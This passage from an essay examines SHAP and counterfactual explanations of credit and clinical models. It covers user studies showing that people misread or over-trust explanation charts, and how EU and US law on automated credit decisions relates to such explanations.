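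Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is uninformative without a region in which it stays valid, and they propose a card that lists this region. In their example, which uses a decision tree trained on German credit data, the advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice still holds if she saves more or if her housing or other loans change, but it could become invalid if she opens a checking account, changes jobs or has a different number of dependants. She would be unlikely to guess that a checking account could matter, and she could not learn this from the counterfactual alone.

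For a decision tree, the software can read this region from the tests that lead to a leaf. For a large forest, the region is much harder to find and may be too small to be useful. If it is too small, the card would show that the advice is fragile but could not make it more reliable.

The bank may also replace its model before the applicant returns. *ElliCE* (2026) points out that small changes in the data can produce a different model with the same accuracy, and that advice that works under one model may fail under the other. Its method approximates the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one, then searches for a change that would lead to approval under all of them. Such advice is safer, but it will often require more of the applicant than the current model does. A bank could instead promise to honour its original advice for a fixed period, which would protect the applicant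 without requiring her to save more.

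## What people conclude from the scores, and what the law asks for

People can misread a correct SHAP chart, or trust a model more just because it comes with an explanation. Even someone who reads the chart properly may lack information that the task requires. Training might prevent misreading, but the chart would still lack that information. These differences also matter legally, because some laws on automated decisions require companies only to give reasons, while others require them to give enough information for someone to challenge the result.

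### A test with placebo explanations

In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested whether importance scores help people pick the better of two models. They recruited 796 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and gave each ten pairs of models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model in each pair was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made it less accurate in New York. Participants saw a bar chart of feature scores for each model and chose the one they expected to be more accurate.

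One group saw SHAP values, and another saw random numbers in the same kind of chart. Two more groups saw the weights of ridge or lasso regressions, which are linear models. The table gives the share of correct choices for models with 19 numerical features and for models with eight more, mostly yes-or-no columns.

| Scores in the chart | 19 features | 27 features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
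| Ridge weights | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso weights | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP values | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

With 27 features, SHAP users did almost 20 points better than a coin toss but only 9 points better than the placebo group, which saw random scores. With 19 features, their advantage over the placebo group was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group chose the model with the smaller error on the listing shown, although the instructions told them not to. That rule would have given the right answer in six of the ten comparisons with 27 features and five of the ten with 19.

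People who saw ridge weights for the larger models did worse than people who saw random numbers. The chart may not be the only cause, because the ridge group was also comparing different models.

SHAP gave novices some help with one task, choosing the more accurate model. Their only training was written instructions and an annotated example of the screen. Loan officers and doctors more often have to decide whether to rely on a single prediction, which this experiment did not test.

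### Misreading a correct score

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools on a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which comes with a plot of each feature's effect.

The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, because software sometimes fills in missing values with the average. The model then predicted high incomes for 38-year-olds, and the charts correctly showed a spike at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One SHAP user concluded "All's good!" after running a statistical test that agreed with the chart, but the test used the same incorrect data.

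On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed, although all had access to a tutorial. Those who used a generalized additive model (GAM) read its charts more accurately than those who used SHAP, and found the work less demanding. The GAM and the model explained with SHAP were about equally accurate, so these results are a good reason to choose an additive model when one predicts well enough.

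Some misreadings come from how people report the numbers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, describes a patient whose SHAP values add up to −0.19 on the probability scale and whose predicted risk is about 36% lower than the average patient's. Both figures are correct. The average risk must be about 53%, so this patient's is about 34%, which is 19 percentage points lower, or 36% lower in relative terms. A clinician who subtracted 36 percentage points from 53% would think the risk was 17%.

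The primer also warns that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision boundary. Those are the patients for whom a small error is most likely to affect the decision.

### Trust that comes with the chart

Kaur and colleagues' survey also tested whether people notice a nonsensical explanation. About half the participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all the groups, about two thirds rated it as ready. One person who saw a scrambled SHAP chart wrote that it made "actual sense" for the model to predict a high income for a married white graduate.

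This shows that many people can come up with an explanation that fits a wrong chart. It doesn't show that charts make people more willing to use a model, because every participant saw one. Most of those who rated the model as ready relied on intuition from earlier projects, not on careful study of the explanations.

Several recent studies with clinicians treat higher trust as a benefit. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians three kinds of explanation for a model that predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. One scored each measurement with Integrated Gradients, a method that resembles SHAP. The others were counterfactuals and anchors. All three increased the clinicians' trust in the model and their sense of understanding it, and the scores had the largest effect.

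In all five of the study's cases, the model rated the patient as high-risk and an expert clinician agreed. The participants never saw a persuasive explanation of a wrong prediction, so the study can't show whether they would have rejected one. The explanations also changed which measurements they considered important for the patient's condition. A score describes the model, so this change helps only if the model is right about the patient. Business researchers make the same unsupported inference when they read SHAP values as facts about the world.

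*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a survey of 12 cardiologists. Eleven agreed that a SHAP-based report on a heartbeat "increases trust" in the model's prediction, and nine would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey did not measure whether the reports improved their diagnoses.

*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* reports a benefit in daily work. After an hour of training, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their schedules, and those who looked more often were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46). The study acknowledges that satisfied nurses may be more willing to look, and it did not test whether the nurses understood the explanations.

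A proper test of over-trust needs some wrong predictions and some cases without an explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes such a test, in which analysts review cases with and without Shapley-based explanations while researchers record the analysts' accuracy, confidence and speed. If explanations raise confidence but not accuracy, people are trusting the model too much.

### Information that the task needs

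Sheh's talk to US insurance regulators, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (2026), distinguished explanations that justify one output from explanations that let people predict other outputs. SHAP only justifies one output. Sheh asked the audience to imagine forming an opinion of a SHAP chart and then learning that it came from a system that works from memorised cases rather than from a standard regression. Anyone whose opinion would change needed information the chart didn't show.

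In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most cardiovascular staff agreed that SHAP was excellent for a quick overview. Eight wanted several types of explanation together, with counterfactuals available when a prediction seemed doubtful.

The gap matters most to someone who thinks a decision about her is wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from recourse, in which the person accepts the decision and tries to qualify next time. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and tells her it would have approved her with £10 more in savings. If £10 should make no difference, the model is wrong about one of the two cases, but its mistake may be approving the person with £10 more rather than refusing her.

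Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even when a person's intuitions are correct, a conflict with a counterfactual, LIME or anchors explanation shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. They do not prove a theorem for SHAP, but they consider one variant of it even weaker because it depends heavily on the model's outputs for people very different from her.

They list three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision:

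- The lender used wrong information about her, and the model approves her once the lender corrects it.
- Other models with an equal claim to be right would approve her.
- She has relevant evidence that the model did not consider.

If 30 of 100 equally good models would approve a loan applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 of them are wrong, whichever decision is correct. A lender who picks one of these models at random has at least a 30% chance of picking one that is wrong about her. Her SHAP values can't be used to detect this risk because they are calculated from the chosen model alone.

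### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court then asked what the company had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

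On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. Its main purpose is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. The Court suggested that a company could tell the person how far "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result.

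A SHAP ranking would give the customer a short account of which data moved her score furthest from the average, but it would not show which change in her data would have led to a different result. To follow the Court's suggestion, the lender in the previous section would have to tell the refused applicant who scored 0.55 that an average repayment record would have been enough for approval.

The Court also requires the explanation to show which personal data the company used. A list of the top four features leaves out the rest, and conditional SHAP can include data that the model never used. A chart of mean absolute SHAP values for all customers would not be enough either, because the right covers the person's own result.

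Companies can't avoid the duty by calling their model a trade secret. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, they must give the protected information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. If given the model and the background data, an expert working for the court could recalculate the SHAP values, which applicants can't do alone.

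### The EU's AI Act and its consumer credit rules

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. Article 13 requires these systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", where deployers are the organisations that use them. SHAP values could help with this, but a bank's staff would also need to know which background data the values use, whether they are on the probability or the log-odds scale, and which cases they apply to. An explanation card could state all of this. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread their charts even after a tutorial, so a developer should test whether staff understand the explanation.

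Article 86 lets people affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". A SHAP ranking could identify some of the main elements if it compares the person with people who were barely approved. The ranking doesn't show the system's role, such as whether an employee could have overruled the score.

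*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks explanation methods by their potential to satisfy the Act, based on how faithful, robust and complex their explanations are. These are useful criteria, but an explanation could do well on all three and still not help a person contest a decision.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 13, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it is uncertain how much people can use it before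 December 2027.

Article 86 may never matter much for consumer loans, because it applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the Consumer Credit Directive does provide it. From 20 November 2026, the directive's rules entitle consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of any automated processing and its effect on the decision. This right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing, whereas the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on it, although the Court reads this broadly.

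### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires something much closer to a ranked list. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, rejected credit applicants have a right to a statement of the lender's reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement to "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action".

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to find these reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. If the score is a sum of points for each feature, the features with the most negative SHAP values are these factors.

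Comparing the applicant who scored 0.55 with all applicants gives one reason, her repayment record. Comparing her with people who just passed gives two, her repayment record first and then her savings. US law accepts either answer. But a list ordered by the size of the SHAP values, regardless of sign, would wrongly start with her income.

The commentary also says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can cite "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, that a SHAP value doesn't show whether raising a feature would raise the score, therefore doesn't prevent a lender from meeting this duty. But the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, which favours marginal SHAP because it gives no credit to unused features.

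The match is less clear for a forest or a boosted model with interactions. The commentary accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results, but such a model doesn't assign separate points to each feature, so there are none to compare those results with. Shanklin and colleagues give an example showing that when a letter lists the top two reasons, SHAP can leave out both features in an important interaction.

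The lower-ranked reasons may also depend on the type of model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features tended to keep their places, while others moved considerably. The study advises lenders to scrutinize unstable features further before using them in explanations to customers. A letter with four reasons, the most that are helpful according to the commentary, could easily include an unstable feature.

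### Whether a ranked list is good enough

The best argument for a ranked list is that some laws require little more. A US lender with a points-based score can meet its legal duty by reporting the factors with the most negative SHAP values. A short list is also easier to read than a full account of the model, and applicants can see which records to check first. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals would cost lenders more, since lenders would have to train several models, respond to applicants' evidence, and let people test changes to their data. Allowing those tests could also expose trade secrets.

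The case against using these scores as legal explanations is strongest where the law is meant to help people contest a decision. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" when they comply with the law on paper but give consumers nothing they can use. He compares a lender to a judge who relies on an expert witness. The judge can't justify a ruling just by citing the expert's conclusion, and has to connect the facts to the relevant rules. A SHAP value can show that late payments lowered a score by 0.10, but not why the lender considers those payments a good enough reason to refuse a loan.

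TreeSHAP can calculate exact values from a forest's own outputs, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) is too sweeping when it objects that a person who challenges a SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation rather than the model. But even exact values do not show that the decision was wrong.

The Court's suggestion might lead companies to replace the ranking with a counterfactual, but that would solve only part of the problem. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in the data or the computation. If a lender has recorded someone else's missed payments under an applicant's name, telling her to save £3,000 more will not reveal the mistake. She needs to see the data the lender used, and the Court confirmed that the GDPR already gives her a separate right to check it. Freiesleben and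 colleagues argue that the GDPR can also be read to let her test corrected values on the model and submit evidence the model did not consider.
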